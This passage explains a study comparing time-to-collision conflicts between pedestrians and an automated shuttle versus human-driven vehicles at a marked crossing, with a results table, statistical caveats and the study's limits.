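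Their main measure was time to collision, the time until two road users would hit each other if both kept their current speed and direction. Suppose a car travelling at 8 m/s is 20 m from the line along which a pedestrian is crossing, and the pedestrian is 3.5 m from the middle of the car's path, walking at 1.4 m/s. Both will reach the point where their paths cross in 2.5 seconds, which is the time to collision. If the car slows to 6 m/s, the pedestrian will be clear before it arrives, so the time to collision becomes infinite.

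Software calculated this value about 30 times a second, and the researchers used the lowest value in each encounter. They classified an encounter as a serious conflict if that value was below 1.5 seconds, a slight conflict if it was between 1.5 and 3 seconds, and no conflict if it was above 3 seconds.

| | Automated shuttle | Human-driven vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 33 | 135 |
| Average lowest time to collision | 3.7 s | 2.9 s |
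| Smallest value in any encounter | Above 1.5 s | 0.33 s |
| Vehicle yielded | 100% | 80% |

All the serious conflicts involved human drivers. However, the two sets of values as a whole did not differ significantly (p = 0.415). The shuttle had no serious conflicts in 33 encounters, but its true rate could still be as high as about 9 per cent.

The difference in yielding is much stronger evidence. If the shuttle had yielded only as often as the human drivers did, it would have had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of yielding 33 times in a row. But Avignone and colleagues found that the shuttle waited until the crosswalk was completely clear, so it may have yielded every time because it was cautious rather than because it predicted well.

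The results come from one lane at one marked crossing, where pedestrians had reason to expect priority. They don't show how the shuttle would respond to someone stepping out on an unmarked road, or how a faster robotaxi would have done at the same crossing. No one has established how many near-collisions of a given severity correspond to one injury for automated vehicles, so the study gives no basis for estimating an injury rate.
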